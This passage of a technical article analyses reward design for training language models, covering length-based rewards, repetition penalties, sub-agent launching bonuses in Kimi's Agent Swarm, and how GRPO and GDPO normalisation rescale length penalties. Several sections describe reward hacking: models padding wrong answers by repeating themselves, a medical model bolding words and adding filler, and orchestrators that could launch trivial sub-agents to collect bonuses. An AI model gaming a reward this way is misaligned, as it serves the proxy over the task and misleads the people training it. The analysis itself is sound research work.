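| Reward | Edits | Rewording | Other facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR-IKE | 85.0 | 77.0 | 34.7 |
| MO-IKE, no penalties | 91.3 | 77.0 | 50.0 |
| MO-IKE, rewording penalty only | 92.0 | 79.0 | 52.0 |
| MO-IKE, other-facts penalty only | 86.0 | 71.0 | 57.7 |
| MO-IKE, both penalties | 92.0 | 79.0 | 57.7 |

MO-IKE kept 23.0 percentage points more of the other facts than DR-IKE. Without penalties, the gain was still 15.3 points, which came from other changes, such as letting the retriever choose and order all types of examples. The penalties added the remaining 7.7 points.

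Raising either weight to 100 changed no result by more than 2.3 points, and the share of other facts kept stayed at 57.7%. If the retriever could have given up some edits to keep more of the other facts, a hundredfold increase in a weight should have shifted the balance. It may already have been choosing the best prompts available to it on all three tests. A required minimum of, say, 80% of other facts kept would at least have exposed the shortfall, because an adaptive multiplier would have kept rising while the retriever fell short of that minimum.

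## Bonuses for longer reasoning and for parallel sub-agents

Some bonuses reward a means to a good answer, such as reasoning for longer or splitting a task among several sub-agents. A model can collect such a bonus without improving its answer. In the two main cases below, the designers added a second term to stop the model from exploiting the first.

### A reward that depends on length

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and longer working gives them room to notice mistakes and try other methods. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied how to train models to reason at length. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long solutions from a stronger model, then trained both with a reward of 1 for each correct answer to a MATH problem. Responses grew until many hit the length limit, usually before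 reaching an answer, so accuracy in training fell, at one point to nearly zero.

They then tried a reward that depends on length as well as correctness, which they call the cosine reward. If u is the length of the response as a fraction of the maximum, the reward is

r₀ at u = 0, r_L as u approaches 1, and r_L + ½(r₀ − r_L)(1 + cos πu) in between

Correct answers have r₀ = 2 and r_L = 1, and wrong answers have r₀ = −10 and r_L = 0. A response that reaches the limit gets −10. The limit in the main runs is 14,336 tokens, which gives the following rewards.

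| Length in tokens | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2.0 | −10.0 |
| 3,584 | 1.9 | −8.5 |
| 7,168 | 1.5 | −5.0 |
| 10,752 | 1.1 | −1.5 |
| Just under the limit | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| At the limit | −10.0 | −10.0 |

The cosine reward discourages waste by scoring correct answers higher when they are shorter. It scores wrong answers higher when they are longer, because Yeo and colleagues wanted the model to think for longer when it was unlikely to be right. In tests with Llama, the cosine reward kept answer length and training accuracy steadier than the plain reward did, and results on other benchmarks improved.

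The effect of a length-based reward depends on whether it rises or falls with length. When the reward for a correct answer rose with length, from 0 to 10, response length grew explosively and the model became worse at finishing within the limit.

### Why padding scores well

Under the cosine reward, any correct answer that ends before the limit outscores any wrong one, and a short, correct answer scores best. But if the model can't solve a problem, its highest-scoring response is the longest wrong answer that stops before the limit. The trip planner in an earlier section had the same difficulty with requests it could not satisfy, because some failures earned more reward than others.

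Padding can also raise the average reward on problems that the model sometimes solves. Suppose it answers correctly with probability p, however much it writes. Going from a very short response to one just under the limit costs 1 point if the answer is right and gains 10 if it is wrong. The average gain is

10(1 − p) − p = 10 − 11p

The gain from padding is positive when the accuracy p is below 10/11, or about 91%. The gain is 8.9 points at 10% accuracy and 4.5 at 50%, but at 95% padding loses 0.45 points. The reward therefore favours padding on nearly every problem that the model does not already solve reliably.

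With enough training, the Llama model began to lengthen its responses to hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. It also wrote "alternatively," less often. Yeo and colleagues counted uses of that word as a rough measure of how often the model tried another approach.

### Charging for repeated tokens

The remedy was an n-gram penalty, where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. The program records every run of 40 tokens in the response. When a run exactly matches an earlier one, each token in the later copy gets a reward of −0.05. The first copy is not penalised, and a token that belongs to several repeated runs still gets only −0.05.

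Yeo and colleagues found that the repetition penalty worked better when applied to the repeated tokens than when applied once to the whole response. Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens of sound reasoning and then repeats 1,000 of them. A single penalty at the end lowers the score of the entire response and provides little information about which part to change.

They also discounted the penalty so that it fell mainly on tokens near the repetition. They trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that can give each token its own advantage, and gave each reward term its own discount factor. With a factor of 0.99 on the penalty, the last token before the copied passage loses about 5 points for the repetition that follows, while a token 500 places earlier loses about 0.03. The reward for the answer had a factor of 1, so it applied in full to every token in the response.

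Two runs with Llama-3.1-8B used the cosine reward, and one of them added the penalty, at −0.05 per token with the 0.99 discount. That run did better on the test benchmarks and produced shorter responses. Yeo and colleagues give these results only in charts, but they list exact accuracies for shorter runs with different discounts on the penalty. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in those shorter runs.

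| Discount factor on the penalty | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 (no discount) | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |

A mild discount gave the best result on three of the four benchmarks. The stronger discount of 0.99 did worse than no discount on three of the four, so the case for a very local penalty is weaker than the explanation suggests. All the runs in the table left the cosine reward undiscounted. When the researchers discounted both the cosine reward and the penalty at 0.99, accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 47.9%, below its level before reinforcement learning.

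The model in that run wrote "alternatively," more often because it abandoned approaches that did not quickly lead to an answer. Early steps towards a solution received almost no reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a token 1,000 places before the end receives about 0.004% of the final reward. The number of changes of approach is a poor measure of good reasoning by itself, because it fell when the model padded its responses and rose when the model gave up too soon.

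### When the penalty is too weak

The penalty makes copied text score lower than new text, but the cosine reward still gives a long wrong answer a higher score than a short one. A model that cannot solve a problem can avoid the penalty by rewording its earlier steps, since only an exact match of 40 tokens triggers it.

Training can still favour even exact repetition. At a discount of 0.99, the penalties for all the repetition after a token add up to at most about 5 points for that token. Suppose a model has written a quarter of the maximum length and has no prospect of a correct answer. If it stops, it gets −8.5. If it copies earlier text until just before the limit, its answer scores about 0 and the discounted repetition penalty is about 5, so its total is about −5, which is better than stopping.

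This arithmetic is consistent with Yeo and colleagues' finding that the penalty needed to be stronger when training accuracy was lower. When the model got fewer answers right, the cosine reward pushed it harder towards length and it repeated itself more. They suggested adjusting the terms during training but left that to future work. A fixed penalty that suits the start of training might be stronger than necessary once the model has improved, and one chosen for easy problems may be too weak for hard ones.

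In *Gazal-R1*, Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) describe the same problem in a 32-billion-parameter medical model. They adopted the cosine reward after a simpler length penalty had shortened responses too much. The model then began repeating phrases, which raised its score, so they added a repetition penalty.

Their version splits the response into runs of three words and penalises it when too many of them are repeats. The whole response gets a single penalty, which their training method, GRPO, applies equally to every token. So they copied the penalty in roughly the form that Yeo and colleagues had found less effective. The threshold has an advantage here, because medical explanations naturally reuse short phrases such as the name of a disease.

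Around step 526 of training, the model started putting nearly every word in bold and adding meaningless filler. Adly and colleagues credit its later recovery partly to their mix of rewards. Reinforcement learning as a whole raised accuracy on three of four medical benchmarks by 0.2 to 2.3 percentage points and lowered it on the fourth by 0.4 points. Adly and colleagues report no comparison that separates the effect of the repetition penalty from that of the other reward terms.

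### Paying an orchestrator to delegate

The second case is Agent Swarm, a feature of Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in early 2026. One copy of the model, the orchestrator, divides a task into parts and launches sub-agents to work on them at the same time. For example, an orchestrator with a hundred companies to research could give ten to each of ten sub-agents.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's technical report, describes the reward for training the orchestrator:

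R = task outcome + λ₁ × launching reward + λ₂ × share of sub-agents that finish their subtasks

Moonshot trains only the orchestrator. The sub-agents are earlier versions of the model with fixed parameters, and the orchestrator treats their reports like any other outside information. This avoids having to assign credit or blame to each agent, which is hard because a task can succeed despite one sub-agent's mistakes or fail despite good work by most of them.

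The launching reward addresses what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does everything itself even though it could delegate. Suppose an orchestrator completes 50% of its tasks when working alone, but at first only 40% when using sub-agents. If only task success were rewarded, it would learn to stop delegating before it had learned to delegate well. An extra 0.3 for launching sub-agents raises the average reward for delegating from 0.4 to 0.7, above the 0.5 for working alone, so the orchestrator keeps practising.

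The same reward also encourages the orchestrator to launch sub-agents that serve no purpose. Moonshot calls this spurious parallelism and added the finishing reward to prevent it. If the orchestrator launches many sub-agents without dividing the work sensibly, some may receive tasks too vague or too large to finish, which lowers the finishing reward.

### Subtasks that are easy to finish

An orchestrator can raise its finishing rate by assigning trivial subtasks. The main text of *Kimi K2.5* gives no values for the weights, so the table below uses invented ones. Launching ten sub-agents earns 0.3, the finishing reward is 0.2 times the share of them that finish, and a completed task earns 1.

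| Behaviour | Task | Launching | Finishing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten trivial subtasks, all finished; orchestrator completes the task itself | 1 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 1.50 |
| Ten real subtasks, nine finished; task completed | 1 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 1.48 |
| Works alone; task completed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Ten trivial subtasks, all finished; task failed | 0 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Ten vague subtasks, none finished; task failed | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 |
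| Works alone; task failed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The finishing reward makes vague subtasks score worse than completed ones, as intended. But trivial subtasks score slightly better than real ones, because a sub-agent is less likely to fail at something easy. Vague subtasks still earn 0.3 for launching, because the finishing reward is added to the launch reward. The example shows only that the combined reward can favor trivial subtasks. Moonshot does not report that its orchestrator learned to assign them.

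Another part of the design concerns time. Moonshot limits each run by its critical steps, which count the orchestrator's own steps plus, at each stage, the steps of the slowest sub-agent:

critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + longest sub-agent's steps)

A job that needs 60 steps takes one agent 60 critical steps, but only 21 if the orchestrator uses one step to split it evenly among three sub-agents. With a limit of 40 critical steps, only splitting the job succeeds, so the task reward itself favours a useful division of work. Moonshot also chose training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within the limit.

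*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) credits both the finishing reward and the critical-step measure with reducing what it calls pseudo-parallelism. Adding idle sub-agents does not lower the step count, but the step measure does not penalise them either. In the example, the orchestrator could launch seven more sub-agents with two-step tasks alongside the three real ones, and the count would still be 21. While λ₁ is above zero, the orchestrator might earn a larger launching reward for these extra sub-agents.

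### Faster searches, but no test of the bonuses

Moonshot compared the swarm with a single K2.5 agent on three benchmarks: BrowseComp, which contains questions whose answers are hard to find on the web; WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts from different sources; and one of Moonshot's own.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
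| Moonshot's swarm benchmark | 41.6 | 58.3 |

The swarm also reached a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. The advantage grew with the target score, because the single agent needed much more time to reach higher scores while the swarm needed only slightly more. In its launch post, Kimi reports an 80% reduction in running time in internal tests.

Part of the swarm's improvement on BrowseComp comes from memory. A long search can produce more text than a single agent can take in, whereas each sub-agent keeps only its own part. A single K2.5 agent that discards old material when it runs out of room scores 74.9, which reduces the swarm's lead from 17.8 points to 3.5. The time savings don't measure total computation, since ten sub-agents working at once may do more work than one agent working alone.

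These comparisons measure the value of running a swarm but not the value of the launching and finishing rewards, because the main text of *Kimi K2.5* reports no results for an orchestrator trained without those rewards. Its training chart shows accuracy and parallel work rising together, but the step limit and the choice of tasks would also encourage both.

Moonshot has kept the approach in later models. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, raised the maximum number of sub-agents from 100 to 300 and the maximum number of steps from 1,500 to 4,000, according to Kimi. Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, a help page, describes a reward with the same three parts: result quality, parallel work and subtask completion. For the K3 swarm, which followed in the summer, Kimi's *Agent Swarm* gives the same training method and the same maximum of 300 sub-agents. Kimi's K3 launch post (2026) does not mention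 the launching or finishing rewards, so it does not show whether Moonshot changed their weights.

### Fading the bonuses out

Moonshot gradually reduces both weights to zero during training. Its stated aim is to encourage parallel work early on and then shift the focus to success at the task. Once the weights are zero, trivial subtasks add nothing to the reward, and all three completed tasks in the table of invented rewards score 1 while all three failures score 0.

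Phasing out the bonuses before training ends guarantees that the final objective is the task reward, whatever form the bonuses had. A potential-based term doesn't need to be phased out because it leaves the best policy unchanged throughout training, but a simple reward for launching sub-agents is not potential-based. Yeo and colleagues kept the cosine reward and the repetition penalty until the end of training, so the final objective still depended on length.

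The timing of the reduction matters. Suppose the launching weight falls steadily from 0.3 to 0 over 900 updates for the orchestrator that completes 50% of its tasks alone and 40% with sub-agents. Leaving the finishing reward aside, delegation scores higher until update 600, when the weight reaches 0.1. If the orchestrator has by then learned to complete more than half of its tasks with sub-agents, the task reward will continue to favour delegation. If it has not improved, training begins to favour working alone, and 300 updates remain to reverse the preference for delegation that the bonus produced.

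Training may not remove a habit that doesn't lower the reward. If an orchestrator launches a few pointless sub-agents and still completes the task, it gets the same task reward as if it had completed the task without them, so the two runs have equal advantages. A somewhat harmful habit can also persist if the orchestrator rarely tries anything else. If it works alone in one run out of 1,000 and training samples eight runs per task, only about one task in 125 will include a run without sub-agents to compare with the others.

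A KL penalty towards a fixed reference model would help remove habits that don't affect the task reward, because it favours the reference model's behaviour when task rewards are equal. K2.5's training also penalises change, but relative to the policy that produced the latest responses. By the time the bonuses have faded, that policy already has any habits it learned from them, so the penalty does not pull the orchestrator back to its earlier behaviour.

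The evidence on whether K2.5 kept such a habit is indirect. *SwarmBench* (2026) tested several models as orchestrators and measured the average number of sub-agents each ran at once and how much time this saved compared with running the same work in sequence. K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once. It saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer, and Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with only a moderate number.

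This result could come from a leftover tendency to launch sub-agents, from training on tasks that suit parallel work, or from dividing the work so poorly that most sub-agents wait for a slow one. Qwen3.5-397B also ran far more sub-agents at once than most of the other models.

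## Penalties for long answers and the effect of normalising rewards

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens on questions that need a few dozen. Designers who want shorter answers usually deduct some reward for length, giving the penalty a small weight so that correctness still matters more. GRPO then rescales the rewards within each group of answers, which can cancel the weight.

### A small penalty with full force

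Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly four times. The shortest answer keeps its full reward of 1, and the other three lose 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 for their length. GRPO subtracts the mean, 0.985, and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.011.

| Answer | Reward | Reward with a penalty ten times larger | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 1.0 | +1.34 |
| Second | 0.99 | 0.9 | +0.45 |
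| Third | 0.98 | 0.8 | −0.45 |
| Longest | 0.97 | 0.7 | −1.34 |

The larger penalty multiplies each deviation from the mean by ten, but it does the same to the standard deviation, so the advantages don't change. (Every standard deviation here divides by the number of answers in the group. Some papers divide by one fewer, which makes the advantages slightly smaller.)

The weight does matter when some answers are wrong. If the fourth answer is wrong and scores 0, the advantages become +0.60, +0.58, +0.55 and −1.73. The rewards for the first and third answers still differ by 0.02, but their advantages differ by only 0.05, compared with 1.79 when all four answers were correct. The same difference in length therefore has about 38 times as much effect on the advantages when every answer is correct.

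Groups in which every answer is correct become more common as a model improves. With 16 answers per question, a model that is right 80% of the time gets all 16 right in about 3% of groups, and one that is right 95% of the time does so in 44%. The pressure to be brief therefore grows during training, even though the penalty's weight stays the same. Shorter answers may be welcome on easy questions, but the model can carry the habit of stopping early over to questions that need longer reasoning.

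*Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) calculates the effect of normalising rewards when those for correct answers are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, where α is the weight of the penalty. The mean is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12, so the shortest answer gets an advantage of √3 (about 1.73), whatever α is. When Arora and Zanette trained a model with rewards normalised this way, its answers quickly became shorter and its accuracy dropped sharply.

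They therefore left out the division, which let α control the trade-off between length and accuracy. At α = 0.1, a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to MATH problems shrank from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and its accuracy fell by only 1%. Higher values of α shortened answers further but reduced accuracy more.

### Correct answers that training discourages

GRPO also subtracts the group's mean reward, which can give a correct answer a negative advantage. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with six answers, three of them correct. The rewards follow Arora and Zanette's formula, which reduces the reward for correct answers according to their length and leaves wrong answers at 0.

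| Length in tokens | Correct? | Reward | Advantage without a length penalty | Advantage with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Yes | 0.73 | +1 | +1.58 |
| 2,500 | Yes | 0.60 | +1 | +1.15 |
| 4,000 | Yes | 0.20 | +1 | −0.18 |
| 2,800 | No | 0 | −1 | −0.85 |
| 3,800 | No | 0 | −1 | −0.85 |
| 3,200 | No | 0 | −1 | −0.85 |

The mean reward is 0.255, so the longest correct answer scores below average, and training makes it less likely. Li and colleagues report an advantage of −0.17 for this answer, calculating the standard deviation by dividing by one fewer than the number of answers. For the advantage of 1 they report without a penalty, they divide by the full number of answers.

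Without the division, the longest correct answer would still be 0.055 below the mean, but a smaller weight would raise it above the mean. The rewards in the example match α = 1, whereas Arora and Zanette tried nothing above 0.4. At 0.4, the three correct answers score about 0.89, 0.84 and 0.68, and the longest gets an advantage of +0.69.

On easier questions, a smaller penalty can make a correct answer's advantage negative, because fewer wrong answers lower the mean. In another example, with eight correct answers out of ten and α = 0.4, the longest correct answer scores 0.63, below the mean of 0.64. Li and colleagues applied six published length penalties to the same ten answers, and each gave at least one correct answer a negative advantage. The worst, which compares each answer with the shortest correct one found so far, gave six of the eight correct answers a negative advantage.

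The signals they call misleading are accurate in one sense, because an answer that scores 0.20 when the average is 0.255 does lower the average composite reward. It gets a negative advantage only because the group contains better answers. If the 4,000-token answer were the only correct one of the six and kept its reward of 0.20, its advantage would be +2.24. The danger is again that the model learns to avoid long answers on one question and then avoids them on others where it can only succeed by writing at length.

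### Comparing correct answers only with each other

Li and colleagues' method, DRPO, replaces the group-relative advantage. It raises the probability of correct answers and lowers that of wrong ones, and length affects only how strongly it raises each correct answer. The strength is proportional to

exp((1 − length / maximum length) / λ)

scaled so that the correct answers average 1. With a maximum of 8,000 tokens and λ = 0.1, the three correct answers in the table get strengths of about 1.85, 0.99 and 0.15. The longest gets little encouragement, but its strength can't fall below zero. A larger λ makes the strengths more equal. The formula is the solution to the KL-penalty problem in the first section, with the length score as the reward and the model's current correct answers as the reference.

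With a 7-billion-parameter model, DRPO shortened answers by 51%, from 3,053 tokens to 1,502, and lost 2.6% of the accuracy it reached without a length term. Arora and Zanette's method shortened answers by 38% and lost 7.1% with its strongest penalty. With its weakest, it shortened them by 11% and lost about 1.4%.

DRPO did best on easy questions. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model cut its answers from 1,563 tokens to 356 and lost 1.1% of its accuracy. It did worse on AIME, a demanding school competition. Li and colleagues combined accuracy and length into one score, in which a 1% loss of accuracy cancels a 10% saving in length. On AIME, this score was negative for both the 1.5-billion and the 7-billion model at every setting of λ.

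*GDEPO* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) protects correct answers more directly, in a system that writes mathematical proofs for a computer to check. Correctness alone determines whether an answer's advantage is positive or negative, and rewards for qualities such as brevity change only the size of the advantage.

### Training runs that shrank and failed

With some length penalties, a model's answers become shorter for a while at little cost, then too short to solve the problems. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, call this reward collapse and set out to find its cause. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 steps with GRPO, using 16 answers per question. A correct answer of length ℓ earned

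1 + 0.3 × (1 − ℓ/L)

where L is the maximum length, 8,192 tokens. A wrong answer earned

−β × (1 − ℓ/L)

and the researchers varied β. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, followed by the average number of tokens per answer. Before training, the model scored 88.8% with 5,553 tokens.

| Step | β = 0, run 1 | β = 0, run 2 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
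| 200 | 86.2 / 5,142 | 87.8 / 4,753 | 89.2 / 4,666 | 88.0 / 4,793 | 88.2 / 5,111 |
| 400 | 88.6 / 4,678 | 87.8 / 2,778 | 87.8 / 2,879 | 88.0 / 3,366 | 86.8 / 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0 / 3,937 | 80.6 / 1,634 | 76.0 / 1,598 | 83.8 / 1,823 | 87.6 / 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0 / 2,977 | 67.8 / 970 | 65.4 / 1,005 | 62.8 / 832 | 82.8 / 1,812 |
| 1,000 | 87.8 / 2,571 | 55.8 / 984 | 62.4 / 881 | 56.0 / 594 | 67.8 / 1,392 |
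| 1,200 | 84.4 / 2,255 | 59.6 / 591 | 65.8 / 901 | 61.8 / 991 | 66.2 / 1,453 |

All three runs that applied a length penalty to wrong answers collapsed, and so did one of the two that did not. Lee and colleagues conclude that this penalty causes collapse, even with a weight as small as 0.01, and that leaving it out is necessary but not sufficient to prevent collapse.

Five runs are too few to establish this. If β made no difference and four of the five runs collapsed by chance, there would still be a 40% chance that the remaining run had β = 0.

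In a broader count, the paper reports that all eight methods it classes as having a continuous length penalty on wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of six others. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the grouping is questionable because the eight include GRPO-LEAD, whose formula in the paper gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length.

### An explanation that points the other way

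In Lee and colleagues' printed formula, longer wrong answers lose less reward. With β = 0.10, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens loses 0.088 and one of 4,000 tokens loses 0.051. A model that can't solve a problem therefore scores better by writing more, as it did under the cosine reward in the previous section. Either the formula or the paper's explanation must be wrong, because Lee and colleagues argue that wrong answers lose more reward the longer they are, so training steadily shortens them until the model stops reasoning.

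The results fit the formula better. Accuracy first fell below 80% at step 600 with β = 0.01, at step 800 with β = 0.05 and at step 1,000 with β = 0.10. If the penalty caused the collapse, a larger β should have brought it on sooner, but the collapse came later. That delay would be expected if the penalty rewarded wrong answers for being long and so slowed the shortening of answers. With one run per weight, the order could still be a coincidence.

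They also argue that GRPO produces explosive updates when every answer in a group is wrong. The standard deviation approaches zero as the answers approach the same length, and they claim that the advantages then grow without limit. This cannot happen, because the deviations from the mean shrink along with the standard deviation.

In a group of G answers, the deviations from the mean add up to zero, so if one answer is d above the mean, the others are d below it in total. The standard deviation is smallest when they share this equally, at d/(G − 1) each. The variance is then

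(d² + d²/(G − 1)) / G = d² / (G − 1)

and dividing d by its square root gives an advantage of √(G − 1). No answer can exceed this. For 16 answers the limit is about 3.87, and for two answers it is 1. Lee and colleagues' own proof for two wrong answers gives exactly 1 before it goes on to claim divergence.

Normalisation turns a trivial difference in length into a full-size update. Two wrong answers of 1,000 and 1,001 tokens get advantages of +1 and −1, the same as answers of 1,000 and 4,000 tokens. Training remains stable, but it responds to a one-token difference as strongly as to the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

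Lee and colleagues suggest that the collapse with β = 0 came from differences in length among correct answers. These differences may also explain the other collapses, because all five runs used the same bonus for short correct answers. This model also produces groups with only correct answers much more often than groups with only wrong ones. On a question that the model gets right 20% of the time, all 16 answers are wrong in about 3% of groups.

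### A bonus that adjusts itself

Lee and colleagues' remedy, ACOER, gives wrong answers no length penalty. It measures length against a budget, set at 85% of the recent average length of correct answers, instead of a fixed maximum. The weight of the brevity bonus starts at 0.02 and grows by 2% at each adjustment while accuracy holds, but shrinks by 5% if accuracy has fallen by at least two percentage points over 100 steps.

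| Test | Before training | ACOER |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.8 / 5,553 | 88.4 / 2,134 |
| MATH-Hard | 76.4 / 7,958 | 78.1 / 3,509 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0 / 13,298 | 36.7 / 8,922 |
| OlympiadBench | 55.3 / 9,579 | 55.3 / 5,177 |

The savings are large, and accuracy held up well overall, though it fell from 78.4% to 74.6% on the hardest problems in MATH-500 (level 5). The gain on AIME is two more correct answers out of 30. The researchers acknowledge that ACOER's small accuracy gains over the other stable methods are not statistically significant.

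Stopping training early would have achieved much of this on MATH-500. At step 400, the run with β = 0 that later collapsed scored 87.8% with 2,778 tokens. ACOER's advantage is that it was still accurate at step 1,200, so nobody had to choose when to stop. But this was a single run, and one of the two runs with a fixed bonus also stayed fairly accurate.

When all 16 answers in a group are correct, GRPO cancels the adjustable weight, as in the example with four correct answers, so cutting it from 0.50 to its minimum of 0.01 would not change the advantages. Lowering the weight can reduce the pressure to shorten answers only in groups that also contain wrong answers.

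### Normalising each term separately

GRPO adds the reward terms together before it rescales them. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that different combinations of rewards can then get identical advantages. For example, if a model answers a question twice and can earn 1 point for each of two goals, total scores of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as total scores of 0 and 2. GDPO instead rescales each goal's reward within the group of answers and then adds the results.

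| Total rewards of the two answers | GRPO advantages | Sum after separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
| 0 and 2 | −1 and +1 | −2 and +2 |
| 1 and 2 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |

When one of two answers meets neither goal, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it meets one goal or both. GDPO gives it twice as much advantage for meeting both as for meeting one. GDPO then divides the summed advantages by their standard deviation across the whole batch of questions, which stops the updates from growing as designers add more reward terms.

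GDPO doesn't restore every lost distinction. In an example with three answers, two meet only the first goal and one meets only the second. Each answer's total reward is 1, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of 0. With equal weights, GDPO does the same, although Liu and colleagues say that it would give non-zero advantages. The first goal contributes +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41, and the second contributes −0.71, −0.71 and +1.41, so the sum for each answer is 0.

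They compared the two methods on three kinds of task. In the first, small Qwen2.5 models learned to call software tools, with one reward for choosing the right call and another for using the right format. Over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it used the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. GDPO's gains over GRPO were smaller for the 3-billion-parameter model.

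For mathematics, the models earned 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME, followed by the percentage of answers over the limit.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 / 91.5 | 23.1 / 10.8 | 29.4 / 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 / 85.6 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 / 71.3 | 54.6 / 2.5 | 56.9 / 0.1 |

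GDPO kept more answers within the length limit than GRPO for every model on all five mathematics tests. It was also more accurate on all five tests for the smallest model, but in only five of ten comparisons for the other two. On AIME, every model in the table was less accurate after training than before.

### Small differences under separate normalisation

GDPO can still magnify trivial differences. In the earlier example, four correct answers lose 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 for length. Their correctness scores are equal, so correctness contributes nothing to the advantages. GDPO divides the length penalties by their own standard deviation, so with equal weights on the two terms the advantages are again +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 before GDPO rescales the whole batch.

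Under GDPO, the same happens in groups that contain wrong answers. With GRPO, the standard deviation in such groups came mostly from the gap between right and wrong answers, which kept the effect of length differences small. GDPO rescales length separately, so that gap no longer limits their effect.

Designers can regain control of the length penalty by applying its weight after the rescaling, as Liu and colleagues recommend. A weight of 0.01 on length then reduces the largest advantage from 1.34 to about 0.013 on both easy and hard questions, which GRPO can't do. But the differences in length are still rescaled first, so answers of 1,000, 1,001, 1,002 and 1,003 tokens get the same advantages as answers of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000.

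The problem does not arise in Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments once every answer is under the limit, because the length rewards are then all equal. In *BalCapRL*, Apple researchers Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained models to caption images using continuous rewards for accuracy, completeness and good writing, and normalised each reward separately. They report better results than with GRPO.

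### When the easy term wins

Under both methods, the mathematics models maximised the length reward within about 100 steps, while their correctness fell. Stopping early is much easier than solving a competition problem. Liu and colleagues then lowered the weight on length for the 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Length weights of 0.75 and 0.5 made little difference, but at 0.25 clearly more AIME answers exceeded the limit.

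Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model solves a hard problem 5% of the time when it stays within the length limit and 30% of the time when it goes over. If a correct answer earns 1 and staying within the limit earns a bonus of w, short answers earn 0.05 + w on average and long ones earn 0.30. Short answers therefore earn more on average whenever w is above 0.25, even though the designers consider correctness at least as important as length.

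Their solution was gating, which adds one reward term only if another has reached a set level. The model received the length reward only when its answer was correct. In the example, the reward for short answers is then 0.05 × (1 + w), and long answers score higher unless w exceeds 5. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results on AIME, again as accuracy and the percentage of answers over the limit.

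| Length reward, weight 1 | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| For any short answer | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 |
| Only for short, correct answers | 53.3 / 29.2 | 57.7 / 12.3 |

With gating and GDPO, the model's accuracy rose above the 55.4% it scored before training. It exceeded the length limit in 12.3% of answers instead of 85.6%. Changing the weight also had more predictable effects, and lowering it from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long answers.

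Lee and colleagues' runs with β = 0 also gave a length bonus only to correct answers, and one of them collapsed. Gating the bonus on correctness prevents short wrong answers from earning it, but does not limit the pressure to shorten correct ones. The form of the bonus may matter. Liu and colleagues' length reward stops favouring shorter answers once they are under 4,000 tokens, whereas Lee and colleagues' bonus keeps rising as length falls to zero. Lee and colleagues also found that rewards with a simple threshold stayed stable.

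For programming, Liu and colleagues combined three rewards: the share of tests passed, a length reward given only to programs that passed every test, and a reward for code that ran without errors. With all three, models trained with GDPO passed about as many tests as those trained with GRPO and produced fewer errors and fewer overlong answers. On CodeContests, for example, both passed 65.6% of tests, but 2.5% of programs had errors with GDPO, compared with 3.9% with GRPO.

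The reward for error-free code was not gated, so a program that ran but failed every test could still earn it. Adding this reward to the first two under GDPO cut the error rate on CodeContests from 13.2% to 2.5%, but the share of tests passed fell on all four test sets, by as much as 3.3 percentage points.

Ye and colleagues gave their model the reward for good writing only if its caption was neither much shorter nor much longer than a reference caption.

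### Whether to divide at all

Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences, but researchers disagree about whether leaving out this step helps. Liu and colleagues tried leaving it out on the tool-calling task with the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

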